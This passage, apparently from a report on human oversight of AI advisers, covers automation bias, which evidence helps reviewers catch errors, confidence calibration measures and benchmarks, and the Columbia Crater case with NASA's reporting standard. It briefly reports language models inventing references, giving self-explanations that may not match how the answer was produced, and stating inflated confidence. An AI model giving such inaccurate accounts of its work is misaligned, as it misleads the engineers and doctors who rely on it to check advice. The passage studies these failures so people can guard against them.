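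When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who had not seen it. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore arise because people and AI systems find the same cases difficult. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

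Copying the AI's mistake and making the same mistake independently are equally bad for safety, since the reviewer approves the wrong advice either way, but they need different remedies. Hiding the advice until the reviewer has formed an opinion might prevent copying, but it can't help a reviewer who would have made the same mistake anyway, because that reviewer needs new information.

The experiments with deliberate errors also had far higher error rates than a plant would tolerate. In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, as were half of the recommendations shown to the misled doctors in Pakistan. Real systems should be wrong less often, but engineers using them may miss a larger share of the errors than the people in these experiments did. Romeo and Conti report that people trust accurate automation more and often stop evaluating its output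 critically.

Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming but also less complete. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart traces that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, so they presumably rejected it in most. The error led to unnecessary drugs in about a tenth of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where some doctors received a chatbot's help. A computer analysis could not distinguish their notes from those of the other doctors, so they probably weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. However, the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

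### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence an AI system gives for its advice may be a source the reviewer can open, a calculation or test the reviewer can rerun, or the model's own account of its reasoning. These differ greatly in how well they protect a reviewer from accepting wrong advice.

When advice cites a source, such as a manual page, an inspection report or a live instrument reading, the reviewer has to check that the source exists, supports the claim and applies to the case. Suppose a system recommends a tightening force for a bolt and cites the manufacturer's manual. The manual may be real and give that figure, but for a different grade of bolt. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a document, but it usually takes an engineer to notice that the figure comes from the wrong table.

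The sources that language models cite often fail even simple checks. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented its references. In the paper's own preliminary study, some participants found that links were broken or led to pages without the relevant information. A citation is therefore weak evidence until someone has opened the source.

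A calculation that the reviewer can rerun is stronger evidence, because another engineer or conventional software can check the answer without relying on the AI system. Repeating an analysis under different conditions can show even more, as the finer mesh did in Tan's wing-spar test. But rerunning a calculation doesn't reveal missing inputs. If the AI system left out the weight of snow on a roof, the rerun will give the same unsafe answer.

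The model's explanation of its reasoning is the weakest of the three. A language model generates this explanation as text, which may not describe the process that produced the answer. For example, the model may generate the sentence "I ignored the faulty meter" when the meter's reading determined its diagnosis.

Explanations produced by separate software after the model makes a prediction have a similar weakness. According to Sánchez, they only approximate what the model did. A small change to the input can alter the explanation, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise a doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

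An account can still be useful if it contains facts that the reviewer can check elsewhere. An engineer can check "The pump is drawing 30 per cent less current than normal" against the ammeter, but has no way to check "I weighed all the sensor data carefully".

### Whether sources and explanations help people catch errors

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and arithmetic questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in nine of them. The researchers then encouraged participants to question ChatGPT, for example by asking it to explain its answer or say why it might be wrong. Participants changed their answers in only three of 47 attempts, but became more confident in 19.

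Opening sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. For example, one participant was asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after checking the sources. This group was too small to measure how much sources help in general.

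In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions using prepared answers from a fictional language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

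People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are therefore a useful warning, but reviewers can't count on them, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the study contained one.

These were general knowledge questions that most people could not answer from memory, and participants could not search the web themselves. An engineer knows more about the subject and has other ways to check. Still, the experiment is a good reason to judge sources and explanations separately instead of treating both as transparency.

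Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested another kind of explanation, which shows how much each feature of a case influenced the AI system's prediction. They gave 200 people AI advice and asked them to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half also saw explanations. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the advice was right only half the time.

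Over 12 cars, participants gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice about once on average, and followed good advice to correct a mistake about 0.6 times. People who found the system more transparent changed their minds more often in both directions. Matschak and colleagues attribute the harmful changes to greater trust in the system's competence and a tendency to hold it responsible for the result. Once they allowed for both factors, people who found the system transparent were less likely to adopt wrong advice.

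However, the researchers could randomly assign only the explanations, not how transparent each person found the system. Someone who already trusts AI may both call the system transparent and follow its advice. The correlations between receiving explanations and changing one's mind were only 0.04 for helpful changes and 0.11 for harmful ones, both small enough to be chance in a group of 200. The experiment gives reason to worry about people who feel they understand a system, but it is weak evidence that explanations cause people to follow its mistakes.

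Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded, consistent with Kim and colleagues' results, that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can encourage misplaced trust.

### Why evidence within reach is not enough

Reviewers can have reliable evidence one click away and still miss an error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students in their last two years of study prescribed drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that would be dangerous to prescribe as written. In some cases, the software correctly warned about that drug. In others, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one. Some cases had no warnings at all.

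Students could open a standard Australian drug reference directly from every warning and from the prescribing screens. The researchers told them that the warnings were occasionally incorrect, and that they should always check the reference and believe the reference if the two differed.

| Software support | Cases in which students missed the dangerous prescription | Cases in which students withheld the safe drug |
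|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warnings | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong warnings | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students did worse with wrong warnings than with no software, even though they had a trustworthy source and clear instructions to use it. Interruptions and longer lists of drugs made no significant difference. The participants were students treating imaginary patients, so qualified doctors might do better. But the result is a serious problem for any plant that plans to link to the evidence and assume engineers will open it.

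Some people follow automated advice without looking at the evidence, and others follow it despite seeing evidence against it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call these weak and strong automation bias. They describe a 1992 flight simulation in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots shut it down, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

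A plant can reduce weak bias by showing the contrary reading on the same screen as the advice. Strong bias is harder to fix, because the person has already seen that reading. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people viewed all the necessary information and still made the error. For such cases, Jovchevski and colleagues suggest tools that make operators stop and reflect before they accept a recommendation. Their argument for these tools is philosophical, so a plant would have to test the tools with its own operators.

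### Evidence that makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to verify. On this view, an accurate, clear and relevant explanation can still be useless to a reviewer.

Suppose an AI system reports that a bracket is missing a bolt and marks the place on a photograph. The engineer can check the marked spot in seconds instead of searching the whole structure. But if a system predicts that a generator will fail within a month and gives vibration as the most important factor, the engineer can confirm the vibration but not whether the generator will fail in that time.

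Sánchez uses a similar idea to explain why AI has helped doctors with some tasks more than others. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, but to check a full diagnosis, a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by about 44 per cent. In a separate trial of 50 doctors working through complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

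The two trials differed in many other ways, and Sánchez calls the explanation a hypothesis. Romeo and Conti give it some support by citing research that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is harder to verify.

Checks that take little effort usually cover what the system reported, so they do little to catch omissions. To help the engineer know where to search for omissions, the evidence would have to show what the system examined and what it left out.

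### Judging before seeing the advice

If advice influences reviewers before they have thought about the case, an organisation could ask for their judgement before showing them the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated criminal trials. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictional AI system also gave an assessment, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case.

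In that case, 66.2 per cent of people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who judged after seeing it.

The benefit of judging first did not last once people saw the wrong advice. After seeing the wrong assessment and having a chance to revise their answer, only 43.2 per cent of those who had judged first were right, compared with 34.2 per cent of those who had seen the assessment from the start. That difference could easily be chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine more clear-cut cases, had a similar result. About 31 per cent of those who judged first gave the right answer in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with about 30 per cent of the others.

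Few people adopted the AI's view. In the first experiment, when the 150 participants confirmed or changed the wrong assessment, 25 agreed with the AI and 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", although the statements pointed clearly one way. Wrong advice can therefore do harm by making people hesitate, even if they don't believe it. In a control room, a hesitant engineer might reduce the feed a little when they should have stopped it or left it alone.

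The participants were members of the public, and real judges or engineers might defend their first opinion more firmly. Agudo and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing food ingredients in which people who judged first were less likely to follow wrong AI advice, though they still sometimes did. Judging first is therefore worth trying, but the organisation should keep a record of the first judgement and decide beforehand what happens if it conflicts with the advice. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI system give its opinion after the person has decided, and that someone else resolve any disagreement. This would suit a design office, but a night shift may have nobody else to ask.

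### Which evidence would expose the suspect meter

In the invented reactor case, the cooling-water meter shows a flow 45 per cent below normal, but the control system has marked the meter as suspect. The second thermometer in the vessel confirms that the reaction is warming but does not measure the flow, so the engineer still needs evidence that would look different if the meter were wrong.

The water's temperature can help check the flow meter. The heat the water carries away equals its flow times its heat capacity times its temperature rise through the jacket. Suppose the water enters at 20°C and normally leaves at 30°C, a rise of 10°C. The record shows it leaving 9°C warmer than normal, so the rise is now 19°C. If the water is carrying away about as much heat as before, its flow must have fallen to 10/19 of normal, a drop of about 47 per cent. The meter shows a similar drop, so it is probably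 right.

If the water were still leaving at 30°C, the same calculation would give a normal flow and show that the meter was faulty. It would also help rule out a fouled jacket, which would let less heat reach the water and leave it cooler than normal. But a much stronger reaction could warm the water even at full flow, so somebody still has to check the strength of the feed. The calculation also requires the temperature of the water entering the jacket, which is missing from the earlier record.

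The record also includes an entry stating that the diagnosis does not rely on the suspect meter. If the adviser wrote that entry, it is only the model's account of its own reasoning. Plant staff can test it by running the adviser again without the flow reading, and then with the reading set to normal. If the diagnosis changes, the entry is wrong. They would need several runs, because the adviser's answers may vary. They would also have to remove any low-flow alarm that came from the same meter, or the adviser could still be using the reading indirectly.

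Few of Lyell and colleagues' students caught the wrong warnings, so the plant should not leave this evidence behind a link. The screen could show the meter's reading, its suspect flag and the calculated flow side by side, with data directly from the control system. It could then prompt the engineer to name the most likely cause before displaying the adviser's diagnosis. At 2°C a minute, the vessel would warm by 1°C during a 30-second pause. If the engineer and the adviser disagreed, the standard procedure for a rising temperature would apply while someone inspected the pump.

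### An experiment with engineers at work

Engineers might catch more errors than the people in these experiments, because they can often recalculate a result. They might also catch fewer, after months of seeing the same system give correct answers. A design office could find out by randomly assigning its routine checks to five groups:

- engineers working without AI
- an AI draft alone
- a draft with the model's explanation
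- a draft with sources that open at the relevant passage
- a draft with a calculation ready to rerun in conventional software.

The researchers would plant errors that AI systems had actually made on earlier jobs, including omissions, and would stop every faulty draft before it left the office. Engineers would consent in advance but would not know which drafts contained errors. The researchers would use the group without AI to measure how often engineers make the same mistakes on their own.

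Besides counting the errors that engineers catch, the researchers would need to record how many correct drafts engineers reject, since an engineer who rejected everything would catch every error. They would also need to record how long each review takes and whether engineers open the evidence. If engineers accept a wrong draft without opening the evidence, the office should make the evidence more prominent, but if they open it and still accept the draft, the office needs a different remedy.

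Researchers plant so many errors partly because realistic error rates would make the experiment large. Suppose engineers catch half of the wrong drafts without evidence, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 70 per cent with evidence. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 93 wrong drafts. If one draft in 50 is wrong, each group would need about 4,650 drafts in total, and more if some engineers are consistently better than others.

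A smaller experiment could first compare two error rates, such as one in 50 and one in four, using drafts without any evidence. If engineers catch about the same share of errors at both rates, researchers could use the higher rate to compare the kinds of evidence. If engineers catch a smaller share when errors are rare, experiments with frequent errors would make reviewers look more reliable than they are, and researchers would need to run the larger experiment. For control rooms, the experiment would have to run in a simulator with real time limits, because emergencies are too rare and too dangerous for planted errors.

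## Can the stated confidence be relied on, and do people use it well?

An engineer who cannot check every piece of advice in depth has to choose which advice to check most closely. The system's stated confidence can guide that choice if advice given with high confidence is usually right and advice given with low confidence is often wrong. Some recent language models come fairly close to this in tests, while others score worse than guessing. People do not always make better decisions even when the stated confidence is reliable.

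### Measuring calibration

A system is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence it states, that confidence equals the proportion of its advice that is right. Formally, let C be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let Z equal 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is perfectly calibrated if Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c for every c that it gives.

Suppose a system issues 100 advisories, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2, so it is overconfident. The Brier score penalizes this case by case. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the advisory is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each right advisory adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the system had stated 0.7 every time,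 the average would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure because a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence, without overstating or understating it. Lower scores are better, and no other single confidence figure would have scored below 0.21.

Another common measure, expected calibration error, sorts the advice into bins by stated confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

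ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|

Suppose the system issues another 100 advisories at 0.6, and again 70 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0.1 in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. Without bins, the errors would partly cancel, because the system is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Average confidence over all 200 cases is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.70, a gap of only 0.05. The choice of bins affects the result, so two published figures may not be comparable.

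A system can have no calibration error at all and still be useless for picking out bad advice. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a system that always quotes its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives right and wrong answers identical scores. A further measure, the AUC, exposes this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The three systems below are each right 70 times in 100:

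| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 50 cases (45 right), 0.5 on 50 cases (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The second system's figure never changes, so a reviewer gains nothing from it after the first day. The reviewer can use the third system's figure to identify the half of the cases that need more time. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three measures together for this reason. A buyer who sees only a low calibration error in a vendor's brochure should also ask for the AUC.

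### Ways to get a figure from a language model

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Developers can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. For questions without options, they asked the model whether its earlier answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence.

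Token probabilities measure how strongly the model favours particular text. They work as a measure of confidence when the answer is a single letter, but less well when it is a long diagnosis, because the model may split the probability between "loss of cooling", "cooling failure" and other phrases with the same meaning. Many companies also do not let customers see these probabilities.

Developers can instead ask the model to state a percentage. This works with any model and takes only one run, but the percentage is itself generated text and can change with the wording of the request. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that ordinary chat models gave rounded figures about 91 per cent of the time on one test, compared with 61 per cent for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The timing of the request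 also matters. A model that has already written out its reasoning has more to draw on, but Steyvers and colleagues suspect that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to generate text that supports it.

A third method is to put the same question to the model many times and count how often the answers agree. If the model diagnoses a failing pump in eight of ten runs, the confidence is 0.8. Agreement measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high confidence score. If the vessel's thermometer has drifted and the model always relies on its reading, all ten runs will give the same wrong diagnosis. The method also takes time and computing power, and somebody has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same.

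Developers can train a separate program to predict whether an answer is right, using past answers that experts have marked. In the simplest version, the program replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level. If a system was right 70 per cent of the time when it stated a confidence of 0.9, it would then display 0.7. This corrects the calibration but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same stated confidence. A more complex program can also use the question and the answer, but it may fail on cases unlike those the experts marked.

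Findings differ on which method is best. Steyvers and colleagues cite work in which asking a model for a percentage was less accurate than reading its internal probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work that found the opposite for models trained on human feedback. It also describes a method that combines repeated answers with the model's assessment of its own answer. This method identified wrong answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT better than the alternatives did. Those models are several generations old, so a plant would have to compare the methods on its own adviser.

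### How well recent models are calibrated

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. Some questions required the models to imagine moving objects, calculate precisely or recall a particular word from a book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875.

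| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 at standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| Guessing and stating 25 per cent | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, although several of them answered reasonably accurately. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind Google's previous generation. So a plant that switches its adviser to a newer or cheaper model can't assume the confidence figures will stay as good.

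The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the leaders' advantage may come from knowing more answers. Even Claude Opus 4.6 was not perfectly calibrated, since its confidence was too low in all four categories. The questions were also short and had one right answer each, unlike most questions on which engineers seek advice.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on a wider range of tasks. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent and their accuracy 79 per cent. They tended to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, the models got only 58.6 per cent right and were overconfident. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

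To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year margin, the average stated probability was 34.2 per cent, but the real probability was 9.6 per cent. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models.

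This pattern probably arises because accuracy falls faster than confidence as a task gets harder. Stated confidence tends to be most inflated on difficult cases, where reviewers most need a warning.

### What training does to calibration

Companies train language models partly by showing people several answers and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this makes explanations too convincing, because people prefer long and detailed ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research in which such training distorted a model's internal probabilities.

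By contrast, training a model directly on its stated confidence can make that confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers trained a model to state how confident it was. Its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while its accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. A model that always stated 35.8 per cent confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model's lower score shows that it had learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones. It was still wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions, but most of its errors now came with low confidence.

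This suggests that overconfidence in language models is avoidable, and that a buyer can reasonably demand better calibration. It doesn't show that the improvement on the test questions would carry over to a chemical plant.

### Why calibration holds only for the cases tested

A calibration result is an average over a particular set of cases, and it can be wrong for a group within that set. Suppose the engineers in the invented reactor case run the adviser in a simulator until it has given 1,000 diagnoses at 90 per cent confidence. It gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. The instruments were healthy in 860 of the trials, and the adviser was right in 795 of those (92 per cent). The flow meter was suspect in the other 140, and the adviser was right in 105 of those (75 per cent). The shift engineer is looking at a suspect meter, so the 75 per cent figure is the relevant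 one.

Calibration can also fail on cases unlike any in the test. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that language models tend to be worse calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Engineers had already met the same problem with conventional software, and it contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### Columbia and the Crater model

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. According to the accident board's report, whose text Spaceflight Now published, engineers used a mathematical model called Crater to try to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Crater predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Its developers had calibrated it on pieces of about three cubic inches. The engineers believed the foam was 640 times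 larger, and the board later estimated 400 times.

Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris, so they regarded it as cautious, and it ignored a tougher layer at the base of each tile. But the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test debris, and they had no evidence that Crater would also overestimate the damage at that size.

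For the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, the engineers used a similar formula calibrated on ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam would have hit the edge at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody did further analysis.

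At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the engineers briefed a manager, Don McCormack. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that Crater was being used far outside its data. An hour later, McCormack summarised their findings aloud, without their charts, to the team running the mission. He acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but introduced Crater as the official evaluation tool and reported that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. The chair, Linda Ham, asked whether that meant no catastrophic damage, and he agreed. The board found that the assumptions and uncertainty in the analysis were never fully conveyed to the mission's managers, who asked no technical questions.

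Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. In a test that July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a panel from a wing's front edge and made a hole about 40 centimetres across, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board concluded that foam had critically damaged the front edge of Columbia's wing and that Crater was inadequate for assessing such damage, according to the findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

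The engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers had refused. The engineers would have had a stronger case if everyone in the meeting had known that the reassuring Crater analysis rested on data from much smaller debris. A better description of Crater's limits would not have revealed the hole in the wing, though, because Crater dealt with tiles.

### What NASA now requires with a model's results

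The accident led NASA to write a standard for models and simulations, as Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, explain. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), requires whoever reports a model's results to decision-makers to include:

- an estimate of the uncertainty, which may be a number, a description in words, or a clear statement that neither is available
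- how they arrived at that estimate
- warnings about broken assumptions, exceeded limits, error messages and known defects, each with at least a rough idea of its effect
- assessments of the model and of this particular use of it, with the findings of any technical reviews
- the qualifications of the people who built the model and ran it.

If engineers use a model outside the range in which they have tested it, they must put a warning on the results. The warning must include the limit, how far they exceeded it and an assessment of the consequences. For Crater, it might have read: "Tested on debris of about 3 cubic inches. This piece may be 640 times larger. We do not know how far off the predicted depth is, or in which direction."

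The standard sets no minimum level of certainty. It makes the weaknesses visible and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the mission. NASA programmes can tailor the requirements with approval. NASA wrote the standard mainly for the design and operation of its own systems, but its reporting rules would suit an AI adviser. Most of them can be followed without calculating a probability.

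### What people make of a confidence figure

Most users of language models see no confidence figure and judge the system's confidence from its prose. In their first experiment on how well people do this, Steyvers and colleagues had 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The ordinary explanations did not convey this information, and people's estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, little better than chance. People also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

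In a second experiment, the models opened their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers selected only the responses where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Plain words can therefore communicate confidence if a reliable method determines which words the system uses.

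People can also learn to correct for stated confidence that is consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI system's confidence and asked them to judge whether its answer was right in each of 50 trials. With an overconfident system, people judged correctly in 55 per cent of the first ten trials and 87 per cent of the last ten. With a system whose confidence was reversed, so that low figures meant it was probably right, they improved only from 42 to 69 per cent, and 44 per cent of that group never really learned the pattern.

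An approver is unlikely to learn as quickly as the participants, who found out immediately after each trial whether they were right. The confidence figures were also unusually informative, since an ideal observer could have used them to reach 97 per cent accuracy. Real losses of cooling are too rare to provide that much practice, so a plant's engineers would need a simulator.

Other experiments differ on how much showing people a confidence or accuracy figure affects what they do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came with confidence scores. The trial in which AI-trained doctors saw accuracy ratings for ChatGPT-5.1 also suggests that such figures help. But in the experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel*, where people answered questions with AI help, the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether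 they switched to its answer.

People may also feel more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty is high. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the difference was at most 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. People were very confident either way, with averages above 5.5, so low AI certainty did little to make them hesitate.

### Why a better figure may not improve decisions

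When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, people became better at judging whether the model was right but did not answer the questions any more accurately. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but lacked the knowledge to find a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model was right in 39 per cent of the same cases.

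An engineer is usually in a stronger position because they can check the answer. A low confidence figure on a beam calculation is a reason to recalculate the beam, and a low figure on the reactor diagnosis is a reason to send someone to inspect the pump. The figure improves the decision only if such a check is available and there is time for it.

People may also ignore a figure because they trust themselves more. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8 per cent of the time. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI. The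 overall success rate did not help them decide which answers to accept, and a figure for each case might have worked better.

In some decisions, a more accurate confidence figure would not change the choice, even for a perfectly rational person. Suppose that cutting the reactor's feed needlessly costs €10,000, and that a loss of cooling costs €1 million if the feed is not cut but nothing if it is. If p is the probability that cooling has failed, cutting the feed is worthwhile when p × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 10,000, which is when p is above about 1 per cent. Correcting an overconfident 90 per cent to 70 per cent therefore makes no difference to this decision. The correction would matter for a decision to replace the pump at once, if that were worthwhile only above 80 per cent. Before paying for better calibration, an organisation should work out which of its decisions a more accurate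 figure could change.

Finally, people can misuse a calibrated figure when they combine it with what they already know. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that people can learn more efficiently how best to use an AI's predictions when its confidence is perfectly aligned with their own. One practical obstacle is double counting. If the adviser and the engineer both rely on the same thermometer, the engineer may treat the adviser's 90 per cent as confirmation of the thermometer reading, although that figure already takes the reading into account.

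### Whether a one-off decision can have a probability

An engineer might object that none of this applies to a single decision. A particular bridge is built only once and will either stand or fall, so nobody can measure how often it collapses. On this view, "90 per cent" is only a feeling expressed as a number.

Life insurers face the same difficulty, because each person dies only once. They can price a policy from a life table, which records how many people of a given age and sex die in each later year. Michael and colleagues used official US tables in the same way to score the models' guesses about individual lives. The probability describes a group the person belongs to. Similarly, "90 per cent" for a bridge can describe how often the adviser has been right about similar designs when it gave that figure.

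The weakness of this reply is that every case belongs to many groups. The diagnosis of the warming reactor is one of all those given at 90 per cent confidence, where the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. It is also one of the smaller group with a suspect meter, where the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time. Neither figure is the one true probability. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest relevant group with enough cases for a stable rate, and to name that group beside the figure.

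One can also test an adviser's stated confidence on cases that have little in common. The questions in ConfidenceBench are all different, but a model that states 95 per cent confidence and is wrong half the time is still plainly overconfident. A design office could score its adviser over a hundred different bridges. It would need to check whether each piece of advice was right, and since a flaw in a bridge may take decades to appear, it would have to do so by independent calculation.

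The objection is much stronger for a new kind of design, where no comparable cases exist, and for the very high figures that Bloomfield and Rushby expect of critical systems. By the same 3/n approximation as for the Utah prescriptions, an office would need three million error-free cases to support a claim of 99.9999 per cent. An adviser that displays such a figure gives the reviewer a number that nobody has been able to test. In these situations, NASA's third option is better. The record should state that no estimate is available, and the reviewer should rely on recalculation, physical tests and safety margins.

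### The confidence entry for the warming reactor

The confidence entry in the invented reactor record can now be completed from the simulator trials:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Confidence | **Diagnosis:** 75 per cent. The adviser stated 90 per cent. In 140 simulator trials with that stated figure and a suspect flow meter, it was right 105 times (plausible range 67 to 81 per cent). **Action:** no estimate available. **Warning:** in the trials the vessel never warmed faster than 1.5°C a minute. It is now warming at 2°C a minute, and the effect on accuracy is unknown. |

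The plant's software should fill in this entry from the log of trials, because a figure written by the adviser would only be more generated text. The entry keeps the adviser's original 90 per cent so that an auditor can check how far off it was. It lists the diagnosis and the action separately, since the trials tested whether the adviser found the right fault, not whether cutting the feed was the right response. Misra and colleagues likewise treat calibration as a separate statistic that cannot change the result of their gates.

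Given the warning, the engineer should not assume that the 75 per cent still holds, or that any error is on the safe side. A similar note could have served the same purpose for Crater. A plant could also set a confidence level below which the adviser gives no recommendation, and the warning would then be a reason not to show one.

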